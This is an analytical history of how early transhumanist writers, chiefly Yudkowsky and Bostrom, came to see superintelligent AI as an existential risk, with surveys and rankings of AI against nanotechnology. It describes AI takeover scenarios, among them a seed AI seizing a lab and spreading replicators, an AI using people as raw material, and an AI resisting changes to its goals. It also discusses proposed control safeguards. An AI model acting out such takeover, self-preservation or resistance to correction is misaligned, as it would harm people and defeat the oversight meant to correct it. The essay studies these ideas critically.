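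In Yudkowsky's scenario, the seed AI starts running on 8 January. At nine in the morning, US Eastern time, it gets past whatever was holding it back and begins to rewrite itself. An hour later, the "newborn Power" takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement to make an assembler. By eleven, copies of the assembler are spreading unseen through the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity occurs across the planet. "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic," Yudkowsky wrote, adding that this was how people ought to run things.

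Almost every detail would also fit a warning. The breakthrough is visible only on a screen in one room. Programs that had been behaving strangely across the internet go back to normal, so anyone who was worried relaxes just as replicators fill the air. Nobody outside the institute has agreed to any of it. The ending is happy only because Yudkowsky assumed, without explaining why, that the Power would do something good.

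In the story, the Power makes the first assembler, so no government gets the chance to start a nanowar. Bryan Moss, another list member, complained that Yudkowsky had skipped the mundane work of starting an institute and writing the software. Yudkowsky answered that by "nothing much happens" he meant that no new technology would disturb the world order before 2007. He was hoping for a good deal of luck, since in July he had estimated that superhuman AI would arrive in 2020 at the current rate of progress.

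### Atoms and indifference

Den Otter had described the same kind of mind as a mortal danger three months earlier. On 22 July he wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed superintelligence and hope it would be benevolent "instead of using our atoms for something more useful". He called the plan suicidally reckless. Bostrom had made a similar remark about atoms in March. In both versions the AI harms people because it uses them as raw material, not because it is hostile to them.

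Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had used almost the same words about attempts to stop or slow the Singularity. He didn't say why the AI would leave people's atoms alone. Earlier in the exchange, Hughes had complained that many AI researchers did not have people's best interests in mind. Yudkowsky told him to add one more name to the list, "after all, I've openly declared that my first allegiance is not to humanity". His posts from the previous December suggest that he meant something milder than the threat this sounds like, namely that he would side with whatever was right even if superintelligences found that it did not favour humans. But people's only protection would still have been his guess about morality.

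On 24 July den Otter agreed that both courses were extremely risky, but thought the Singularity had far more destructive power. He wrote that causing one was like using a nuclear weapon against a riot.

A list member called Sayke parodied the October script by adding a scene in which Yudkowsky climbs onto the institute's roof and shouts questions about the meaning of life at his creation. The AI sees him as a monkey that cannot hurt it, finds no need to answer and disassembles him. Sayke kept Yudkowsky's plot and changed only the AI's attitude. List members could read this frightening version within hours of the hopeful one.

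Yudkowsky objected that a Power was no more a "super-AI" than a super-human. He added that if Powers disliked mortals, mortal life was doomed, and nothing anyone did beforehand would help enough to justify its risks. He said he had chosen the path with the best odds and that the next best was ten times worse.

The following day Yudkowsky argued that waiting until a survival capsule had reached Alpha Centauri might very slightly reduce the risk of extinction, but that no action against AI would improve humanity's overall chances. He believed the world was heading for either a nanowar or superintelligence, writing that "our choice is between destruction and the unknowable," and concluded that the best course was to create AI as fast as possible.

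These replies are much less trusting than the script, because someone who calls the outcome unknowable isn't promising that it will be kind. Yudkowsky's main claim in October 1999 was that builders could not affect how a Power would treat people, so they had nothing to gain by taking longer. In the threshold model, rushing is then the better choice whenever an AI would protect people better than they could protect themselves. Yudkowsky had to give up the belief that care made no difference before he could see AI as a threat that people could do something about.

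### Friendliness as a design problem

Yudkowsky began to give it up within a year. In September 2000, two months after founding the institute, he paused work on a paper about programming an AI and began what he expected to be a small companion piece about making one friendly. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced a draft on 18 April 2001. The draft had taken eight months and was more than twice as long as the rest of the original paper. A Wired News reporter covered it that week and described the danger as a very smart computer that gained the power to harm people, through nanotechnology or some unexpected means, and decided that it did not need them.

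The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), came out on 15 June with endorsements from Goertzel and Drexler. Drexler credited the institute with starting to fill a major gap in people's understanding of the human future.

Yudkowsky kept the main premise of his 1999 script and turned it into a design requirement. He wrote that an engineer planning a toll bridge should assume half the forecast traffic when estimating revenue, but ten times the forecast when deciding how strong to make the bridge. By the same reasoning, someone designing a Friendly AI should assume a hard takeoff and an AI with powerful nanotechnology that no balance of power would restrain. An AI that stayed friendly under those conditions could probably also run a city's traffic lights safely, but the reverse might not hold. He also thought this extreme case was the most likely, and that the first self-improving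 transhuman AI would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

His view of goals had changed much more. In February 1999 he had called goals "entirely unnecessary", and now he wrote a work about them that was almost as long as a book. He argued that any AI has to acquire knowledge and skills, so learning what people consider friendly was similar to other problems in AI. The problem specific to Friendly AI was building a mind that wanted to learn what people consider friendly. This is close to Bostrom's 1998 distinction between knowing what is good and wanting to do it.

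Yudkowsky still hoped that the AI would correct its builders. It would treat its programmers' statements as evidence that might be mistaken, and a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if every programmer had misunderstood what that was. A critic might imagine an AI that is asked to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and turns the Solar System into computers to do it, killing everyone. He answered that everybody who hears this story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might not need a list of prohibitions.

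One of Yudkowsky's proposed safeguards was a "controlled ascent". The AI would normally place a high value on its own long-term growth, say +1,000 for each increment. If it made 50,000 improvements that no programmer had checked, that value would fall to −100, and it would stop seeking growth and call the programmers. At 51,000, the value would fall to −10,000, and the AI would suspend itself until they arrived. The safeguard works only if the AI already accepts that it might be wrong and that its programmers could help, so they would have to instill that attitude before the safeguard was needed. Yudkowsky also wanted any pause to be short, because a careless project might overtake a careful one.

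In this work, Yudkowsky was surprisingly unworried about an AI gaining power. He argued that people fear power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI would have no such tendency unless somebody gave it one. He saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not race to superintelligence and to the greatest possible control over matter. He admitted that this depended on only humans being corruptible. It also depended on the AI already being friendly, since an AI with no desire to dominate can still do great harm while pursuing another goal.

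In the 1999 posts, Yudkowsky wanted AI to save people from a nanowar. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he also wanted his Sysop to save them from other AIs. He imagined each new superintelligence running its own community. Most would be good, but if new ones kept appearing, one would eventually be an aggressor and take everything its neighbours could not defend. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence had, say, a one percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among a hundred would be about 63 percent. The Sysop was meant to prevent this by being a single system underlying all the others.

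He still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, and like Bostrom he argued that succeeding with AI would reduce the danger of nanotechnology more than succeeding with nanotechnology would reduce the danger of AI. A Friendly AI working on nanotechnology might develop defences and refuse to develop weapons. But he had changed his mind about using nanocomputers to create AI. In March 2000 he had asked for nanocomputers on which to build an AI by brute force, or even to evolve one. A year later, he warned that abundant computing power would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly, and that evolving an AI would make friendliness harder. With enough computing power, someone might create an AI by accident.

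That warning gave Yudkowsky a new reason to hurry. Computers would keep improving whether or not anybody built a molecular assembler, and each improvement would let less capable programmers attempt an AI. He therefore wanted a Friendly AI to arrive soon after the hardware first allowed it. He was optimistic that making an AI friendly would not slow a good project much, since he expected that work to take at most about a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI.

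### Both roles in one paper

In his 2003 paper containing the paperclip example, Bostrom presented AI as both protector and threat. He expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology people could already foresee, including molecular manufacturing, for which he cited Drexler. He thought molecular manufacturing would allow uploading, an end to ageing, self-replicating space probes and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Gubrud had doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. If Bostrom was right about the weapons, a superintelligence would have much less reason to hesitate before such an attack.

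A mind with those means might have no rivals. Bostrom wrote that it could kill everyone else, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their attempts to interfere, so the result would depend on its top goal. Its builders might deliberately make it serve only themselves, or they might mean well and still give it a goal like making paperclips. He also worried about a "false utopia", which would look desirable to people now but permanently lack something essential to a good life.

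Yudkowsky had once counted on an advanced mind outgrowing a bad goal, but Bostrom explained why it probably would not. An AI with a definite top goal will judge a proposal to change that goal by whether the change would help achieve it, and usually it would not. He compared this to friendship, since a person who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. The argument is reassuring if an AI starts out friendly but alarming if it starts out wanting paperclips, because Bostrom expected such an AI to resist any attempt to alter its goal. The argument applies less clearly to minds without a single explicit goal, and Bostrom said that humans may not have one.

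Even so, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, "with great care, as soon as possible". He did not say how much delay that care would justify. In 1998 he had already wanted builders to give superintelligences strong moral drives, and in 2003 he still thought a well-made one would be the best protection against nanotechnology, so he had not switched from seeing AI as a protector to seeing it as a threat.

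### Why a shield would not help

Kurzweil (2006) explained why he thought people could not defend against a threatening AI in the way Drexler had hoped to defend against replicators.

Kurzweil began with nanotechnology. Ordinary grey goo did not worry him much, because it would spread slowly from one place and people could see it coming. He was more afraid of replicators that first spread unnoticed through the biosphere, using only one in every thousand trillion of its carbon atoms, and then all began copying at once. He estimated that they would use up the rest in about 90 minutes. That would take about fifty doublings of roughly 108 seconds each, close to the fastest rate that Freitas had thought possible. Nobody could design a defence in that time. A defence installed beforehand would also have to spread through the biosphere, and Kurzweil admitted that it would look just like the first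 stage of the attack.

He still thought defence was possible, but said that "the solution has to be more intelligent than the challenge". Nanotechnology could protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent machines could protect them from hostile nanotechnology. Neither could protect them from a hostile intelligence greater than their own.

Kurzweil's rule makes more sense if it means that the designers of a defense must be cleverer than the attacker. It is too strong if it means that every defender must be, because white blood cells aren't clever, and Butler had suggested that machines on guard need not be either. A clever designer can finish a shield against replicators in advance, because they cannot study it and invent a way around it. A superintelligence could keep inventing, so the shield's human designers would have to keep up with it.

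The obvious remaining defender is another superintelligence, with better goals, that people have built first. In *Creating Friendly AI*, providing this defence is one of the Sysop's jobs. Goertzel later proposed a more modest version, the "AI Nanny", because he thought nobody yet knew how to make a fully friendly AI. The encyclopaedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes it as a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would protect people from dangers such as nanotechnology and hold back other AIs until people had dealt with the problem of safety. But a system with those powers would already have to be fairly trustworthy.

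Kurzweil's answer was to keep civilisation open and democratic, because AI would grow out of it and merge with human bodies and brains. He conceded that this was not foolproof. It depends on machines absorbing the values of the society that makes them, and in Bostrom's paperclip example, well-meaning programmers still build a dangerous AI.

### What Yudkowsky said about his mistake

By the end of 2004, Yudkowsky was openly calling his earlier view wrong. On 29 December he answered Justin Corwin, an SL4 member who had been trying to explain to investors what AI might be worth and wanted a cautious account of what it was likely to do for people. Yudkowsky replied that AI was likely to turn the Solar System into paperclips, and that getting it to do something *for* people would take "a little more work".

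He wrote that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, and partly blamed an older argument. His parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had primed him to make the opposite mistake about AIs.

In 2001 he had expected friendliness to be a small part of the programming, but in the message he wrote that Friendly AI was more difficult than AI, because it ruled out any method the programmer did not understand. He missed the days when he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He used to say that nobody could predict a mind beyond the human level, but now he would start a Friendly AI only if he could make some very strong prediction about its effects.

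His view of the race also changed. In 1999, he thought AI had to arrive before nanowar. By 2004, he wrote that somebody had to build a Friendly AI before somebody else "hacks together" a self-improving program that was not friendly. Hurrying is less useful in the second race, because each shortcut makes a project more like the rival it is trying to beat.

In September 2008 Yudkowsky told the story in a series of blog posts. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the enthusiasm for technology he grew up with. In later posts, he wrote that in 2000 he believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right at all. He disliked the idea of people fighting over the Singularity, and around that time he began to think technically about giving an AI a morality. In 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a fallback in case life turned out to have no meaning.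 *Seq Rerun Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a LessWrong post, calls this a "line of retreat". It let him reconsider his views on ethics slowly, without first admitting that he had been wrong.

Yudkowsky's posts from the time partly support his later account. In September 2000 he planned only a small companion piece on the subject, which suggests that he considered it secondary, and *Creating Friendly AI* does not admit any error. But "inevitable benevolence" oversimplifies what he had believed. In December 1998 he admitted that there would be a real problem if superintelligences were not bound by morality, and in January 2000 he cheerfully accepted even odds of extinction. His writing from those years deserves more weight than his later memory, and it shows that he often hoped for benevolence but thought he could not influence it. His homepage later advised readers to treat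 anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

### The same power with a different goal

In a chapter on AI as a global risk, published in an academic book the same year as these recollections, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would look for "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. His main example was molecular nanotechnology, because its basic operations are fast and it can grow by copying itself. He suggested that an AI might use custom-made proteins to build crude molecular machines, then use those to build better ones.

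Yudkowsky also wrote the best-known version of den Otter's remark about atoms. The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Den Otter had made the point in 1999 as a criticism of Yudkowsky, who had dismissed it.

The 1999 script and the 2008 chapter share most of their reasoning. In both, a seed AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people. It soon controls nanotechnology, and nobody can stop it after that, so what happens to everyone depends on its goals. In 1999 Yudkowsky hoped that the goals would turn out well without much help. By 2008 he thought that almost any goal would leave people dead unless somebody had designed it carefully.

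Whether an AI's speed is good or bad depends on its goal. In the script, it is good that the whole process takes five hours, because nobody has time to panic or start a war, but the chapter treats speed as one of the worst features, because nobody has time to notice a mistake and correct it. Yudkowsky's view of the AI's lack of human emotions changed in the same way. In 2001 this lack reassured him, since a machine without an evolved love of power would not become a tyrant, but in 2008 it no longer did, since a machine without affection for people would have no reason to spare them.

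### Arguments, dates and audiences

Better arguments about goals are the best explanation for the change, but they took time to have an effect. Bostrom had put the main one to Yudkowsky in December 1998, and den Otter and Sayke had described the indifferent AI in 1999. Yudkowsky understood their arguments but rejected them. His views changed after September 2000, when he tried to work out in detail how an AI could keep a goal while rewriting itself. That timing suggests the design work persuaded him more than the debate had. It is hard to be sure, because founding an institute within two months of that work had also made him responsible for a real project.

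Fading hopes for early nanotechnology fit the timing of Yudkowsky's change of view less well. When he began work on Friendly AI, he still expected assemblers by about 2010, and in 2001 he still gave the danger of nanotechnology as a reason to build AI first. Expecting nanotechnology later would also have made building AI less urgent, but it would not have given him a reason to think an AI more likely to kill people. It may explain why, in 2004, he described the need to finish before a careless AI project instead of before a nanowar. By then, his argument about computing power also gave him a reason to hurry that did not depend on assemblers.

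A change of audience might have changed what he emphasised. He wrote in 2004 that people's answers shift towards whatever questions others keep asking them, and he warned Corwin that arguing with investors would make him forget about safety. From 2001 the institute was also addressing people who had never heard of Powers and needed to be told why an AI would not necessarily be friendly. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that appeared on Kurzweil's website that May, used the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* to explain unfriendly AI.

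But the audience cannot explain most of the change. Some readers of the hopeful script in October 1999 thought it would end in death, and Yudkowsky wrote some of his gloomiest remarks of 2004 for SL4, his own mailing list for enthusiasts. He also wrote there that he would have made his mistake about benevolence even if nobody on the Extropians list had argued with him about it.

New readers found nanotechnology harder to believe than AI. In *For FAI*, an online discussion of whether nanotechnology helps the case for Friendly AI, one reader thought programmable replicators were less likely than a human-level or superhuman AI. The reader could think of many objections to the replicators but very few to the AI, and suspected that people had added nanotechnology to make the future sound more plausible. Adding it makes the story less probable, since AI with nanotechnology cannot be more likely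 than AI itself. Yudkowsky had partly answered this in 2001, when he wrote that a transhuman mind would be enormously powerful with or without nanotechnology. If that is right, the danger does not require nanotechnology, but people would then need another explanation of what the AI could do and how much warning they would have.

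## Lists of existential risks that paired nanotechnology with superintelligence

While list members argued about whether nanotechnology or AI was more dangerous, other writers asked how likely humanity was to survive all the dangers it faced. The philosopher John Leslie published a book on human extinction in 1996. Joy's article in *Wired* followed in 2000, Bostrom's paper on existential risks in 2002, and a book by the British astronomer Martin Rees in 2003.

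Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Rees gave civilisation a 50 percent chance of surviving to 2100, according to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Rees's also covers a collapse that leaves some people alive.

Leslie thought that anyone who accepts Brandon Carter's "Doomsday Argument" should substantially raise their estimate of the risk. If humanity lasts for millions of years and settles the galaxy, people alive now are among the first tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. Carter argued that we should be reluctant to believe we are so early, which is a reason to expect humanity to end sooner. The argument only raises an estimate that a person has already made by looking at particular dangers. Bostrom thought that some of the conditions it needs do not hold.

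### Joy and self-replication

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. Kurzweil was arguing that people would become robots or merge with them, which Joy had always considered science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and the passage that troubled him most described people letting machines make more and more of their decisions until switching the machines off would be suicide. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, had written it. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

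Joy read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and found it calming because it made great progress seem almost inevitable. In October 1989 he spoke at the Foresight Institute's first conference and warned that scientists could not ignore the ethical issues. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. In 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's book and thought some of its proposed safeguards were naive. So much of his fear of grey goo came from Drexler, while his fear of intelligent machines came from Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

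Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also expected small groups to be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information. He thought one technology would help produce another. He expected molecular electronics to keep computers improving until about 2030, when they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 and an intelligent robot might be possible.

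Self-replication explains the danger of an engineered plague or grey goo better than it explains the danger of AI. Joy took his account of the robot threat from Moravec, who compared robots to the North American mammals that displaced South America's marsupials. Competing robot industries would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. That danger comes from a large population of machines, but a single superintelligence with a bad goal might be just as deadly. Joy thought runaway copying inside a computer network could at worst disable the network. His list therefore doesn't really cover the kind of program that Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to build that July.

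Joy rejected active shields because a shield might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative, and his model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that inspection would be harder for the new technologies, since companies were developing them for sale and would want to protect their secrets. Giving up a technology that might cure most diseases is also much harder than giving up a weapon.

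### Bostrom's four classes

Joy grouped three technologies by how they might run out of control, while Bostrom classified risks, whatever their cause, by how many people they would affect and whether the victims could recover. In his scheme, a stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

Bostrom counted the first atomic test as the first human-made existential risk. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but it qualified as a risk because they could not be sure of that beforehand. By the same reasoning, molecular assemblers are a risk as long as nobody knows whether they can work, even if Smalley was right that they cannot.

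Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes, whose names come partly from a poem by T. S. Eliot. Three of the definitions refer to "posthumanity", a society of people who have much greater abilities and much longer lives because of technology.

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | An attack with replicators; nuclear war |
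| Crunch | Human life continues but can never reach posthumanity | Exhausted resources; a world government that stops progress |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | A takeover by one upload or by a flawed superintelligence |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what people value | Evolution towards minds that care only about competing; conquest by aliens |

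These classes depend on the transhumanist hopes that Bostrom shared with many Extropians. He counts it as a disaster if people never become posthuman, even if they live contentedly for a million years. Joy's relinquishment could itself be a crunch if it permanently stopped progress. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of academic work on the subject, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the criticism that most people would probably not share Bostrom's ideal of a desirable future. This criticism matters much less for bangs, since a person can reject transhumanism and still want humanity to survive. Bostrom thought a bang was much more likely than a crunch.

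### How Bostrom ranked the bangs

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we may be living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo
7. Something unforeseen
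8. A disaster caused by a physics experiment
9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

He offered the order as a basis for discussion and did not make any firm claim for it.

Most of the reasoning behind the two nanotechnology entries came from the Foresight Institute's circle. Bostrom cited Drexler and Freitas on replicators and Gubrud on arms races. He ranked accidents well below attacks because engineers could take precautions, for which he cited the Foresight Guidelines. He didn't think the distinction between accidents and attacks would always be clear. Nuclear reactors cannot destroy the world, but the same science produced missiles on hair-trigger alert that might start a war by accident. Armed forces might adopt replicators in a similar way, and a government might keep its weapons somewhat out of control to make its threats more frightening.

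The AI entry is much shorter. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence turns the Solar System into a calculating machine to solve a mathematical problem. He assumed that the machine's intelligence would give it the power to do this and did not explain how. The example is nearly the same as the one in *Creating Friendly AI*, and Bostrom referred readers to an earlier version of that work for further analysis.

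AI's fourth place among the bangs makes it look less important to Bostrom than it was. His shrieks also include a flawed superintelligence and an upload that takes over the world, and he warned there that a small group controlling the first superintelligence could impose its values on everybody. Because he ranked each class separately, AI has no single overall rank. His definition of a bang is also hard to apply to AI, because it requires all intelligent life from Earth to die out, and an AI that killed everyone and kept running would itself be intelligent life from Earth.

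The AI danger Bostrom described also differed from Joy's. Bostrom was worried about a machine too intelligent for people to fight. He said in a note that robots of roughly human ability were extremely unlikely to exterminate people in an ordinary war.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no time frame. He supported it partly with considerations that do not depend on guesses about particular technologies. For example, the absence of any sign of alien civilisations might mean that most of them destroy themselves, although he thought it just as consistent with life rarely developing civilisation. He also suspected that people underrate sudden extinction because it does not make a good film. He gave no calculation that produces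 the 25 percent figure, but his case for studying the subject does not depend on it, since he thought even a risk of about one percent would deserve serious attention.

### The 2008 book and conference

In July 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) brought together 25 experts on dangers that included natural catastrophes, nuclear war, terrorism, global warming and totalitarianism. The book treated advanced nanotechnology and general artificial intelligence as separate subjects, and Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI as a global risk. A global catastrophe need not threaten the whole species. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and Cirkovic suggested a threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. The book therefore placed writers on superintelligence beside specialists in disasters that had already happened or that astronomers could measure.

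Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a conference on the same subject from 17 to 20 July. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) describes it as a meeting of scholars from many disciplines on topics ranging from supernovae and pandemics to nuclear terrorism and nanotechnology.

Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a report by a journalist whose travel the institute paid for, says that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism accepted that neither would cause extinction. It then presents self-improving AI and nanotechnology as the two risks that could cause it.

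Yudkowsky told the conference that two AIs could differ from each other far more than people differ from chimpanzees. He said there would be no final battle, nowhere to hide and only one chance to get a friendly AI right. Although he was far more worried about AI by 2008, he still presented it as a possible protector, calling it a "global catastrophic opportunity" because a friendly one could help people with their other risks.

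Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, spoke later the same morning about desktop factories. They warned that weapons made in these factories would encourage first strikes. Treder thought that the loss of most jobs might lead to social disorder, which a charismatic leader could exploit to become a world dictator. Phoenix wanted urgent research into whether attack or defence would be stronger, and he suspected attack. Neither their argument nor Yudkowsky's depended on the other's technology. In Reason's account, they worried about what people would do with nanotechnology, while Yudkowsky worried about what an AI would do by itself.

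### The Oxford survey

People at the conference also filled in an informal survey about the chances of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
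| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Nanotechnology weapons and AI tied as the most likely causes of extinction. The median chance that nanotechnology weapons would kill a billion people was twice the median chance that they would kill everyone. For AI the two medians were the same, which suggests that many participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. Like Bostrom in 2002, participants thought a nanotechnology attack was much more likely to cause extinction than a nanotechnology accident, in their case ten times as likely.

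The 19 percent is the median answer to a separate question about the total risk of extinction, not a sum of the figures for individual causes. Those figures add up to about 17.6 percent, but the causes overlap, since a nuclear war is also a war and a country at war might use nanotechnology weapons.

These results are weak evidence about the actual risks. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take them "with a grain of salt". They plotted the answers as dots but did not say how many people had responded. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If three people answer 2, 5 and 10 percent and two more leave the space blank, the median of the written answers is 5 percent, but it falls to 2 percent if both blanks meant zero.

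The two also warned about biases. People tend to give a danger a higher total probability when it is split into parts, and they overrate dangers that come easily to mind, as these probably did for participants who had come to Oxford to hear about catastrophes. People who attend such a conference are also likely to worry more than most experts in their fields.

Later estimates have similar problems. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that researchers have no comparable extinction to learn from. The 2008 survey is better evidence of what one group of concerned people believed than of the risks themselves. They thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to end humanity.

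When asked for advice to policymakers, they disagreed. Some wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology and AI. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the right people would control the technologies and could use them against other risks. The Extropians had argued over much the same choice nine years earlier.

### Nanotechnology's later place

Nanotechnology lost its shared first place over the following years. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, which used a newer name for molecular nanotechnology, Beckstead (2015) called the technology hypothetical and said its feasibility was still disputed. He considered grey goo, but also whether the technology might make weapons easier to develop and produce. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, likewise wrote that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible. They treated AI as one of several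 areas it would affect, along with the environment, military affairs and space travel.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, or roughly 17%. According to Fodor (2020), a critic of the book, Ord attributed about ten of those percentage points to AI and three to engineered pandemics. That leaves about four for all other dangers, including nanotechnology and unforeseen risks.

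Ord's total is close to the survey's 19 percent, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, but AI accounts for much more of it, about 60 percent. In the 2008 survey, the median for AI was about a quarter of the median for the total. Both sets of figures are largely guesswork, and the comparison is rough because Ord counted every existential catastrophe while the survey's participants estimated only extinction.

ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review gives AI its own section and nanotechnology one sentence, after a discussion of whether physics experiments could destroy the Earth. The sentence describes nanotechnology as a theoretical technology that nobody has developed, and cites Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper on safe manufacturing.

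Beckstead, ÓhÉigeartaigh, and Umbrello and Baum all mention that nobody has developed the technology or that it may not be feasible. These doubts may have pushed it down the lists, but they cannot be the only reason, since nobody had built a superintelligence either. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that a rapidly growing number of leading researchers think human-level AI is feasible within decades or even years, although many also think it is highly unlikely to cause extinction. None of these sources reports such a forecast about assemblers from a comparable group. Drexler's move from free-living replicators to desktop factories had also made the most vivid nanotechnology disaster seem less likely.

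The dangers people compare with AI also changed. Joy had compared intelligent machines with genetics and nanotechnology. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without mentioning nanotechnology.

In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They thought these bacteria would probably resist predators and get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Drexler had raised a similar fear in 1986 about tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and outcompete real ones. Mirror bacteria would be living cells and would not need an assembler, so Smalley's objections would not apply to them. The scientists' proposal was close to relinquishment, but it covered one line of research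 instead of three whole fields.

### A separate danger or a tool of AI

Classing AI with other existential risks gave people reasons to take it seriously that had nothing to do with computers. Bostrom argued that nobody can learn from an existential disaster by trial and error, because there would be no second attempt. Institutions developed for smaller disasters may not suit existential ones. Every country benefits when one reduces the risk, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The harm is also far greater if we count future generations. Someone could accept these arguments while thinking about asteroids and then apply them to superintelligence, without ever having read the Extropians or SL4 mailing lists.

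Because the lists gave nanotechnology and AI separate entries, later writers could also rank nanotechnology lower without moving AI. This would have been harder if they had followed Yudkowsky's 1999 script or his 2008 chapter, in which an AI gets its physical power largely from nanotechnology.

Listing AI and nanotechnology separately left it unclear where to count an AI that uses nanotechnology to kill people. Bostrom's paper allows for this when it describes an upload that perfects nanotechnological designs, but it classes the upload as a shriek and the nanotechnology attack as a bang. In the Oxford survey, deaths caused by an AI's replicators would fit under both AI and nanotechnology weapons.

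Classifying disasters by who causes them or by the weapon used can change a ranking without changing the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has an 8 percent chance of killing everyone and would use nanotechnology in three-quarters of those cases. Suppose also that people have a 2 percent chance of killing everyone with nanotechnology themselves. Classifying by who causes the disaster gives AI 8 percent and nanotechnology 2, while classifying by weapon gives nanotechnology 8 percent and AI 2. The total is 10 percent either way. Some of nanotechnology's decline may therefore reflect a habit of classifying disasters by who causes them.

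The probabilities also depend on which technology comes first, which Bostrom listed among the questions he would need to answer before making a proper estimate. If superintelligence arrives first, it may control every assembler, and most of the danger in his top entry becomes part of the danger from AI. If assemblers arrive first, people could use them in a war before any AI is involved. Strict controls on assemblers would help in that second case but would do less against a superintelligence, which might build assemblers in secret or find another way to act.

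## How people, money and meetings carried the concern into AI institutions

In April 2001, before he published his list of existential risks, Bostrom presented an early version to a nanotechnology audience at the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates Gathering in Palo Alto. In his acknowledgements, he thanked that audience, and he thanked Freitas, Gubrud, Hanson and Treder for comments, along with Brian Atkins, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute nine months before the meeting.

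These names show that people working on nanotechnology, transhumanism and AI knew one another by 2001, but not what any of them contributed. Bostrom also thanked the ethicist Peter Singer, but that doesn't show that the idea of existential risk came from the animal rights movement. Belonging to the same group gives people a chance to exchange ideas, and a donation can keep an organisation going without changing what its staff think. Citations and people's own accounts of what persuaded them are better evidence of influence.

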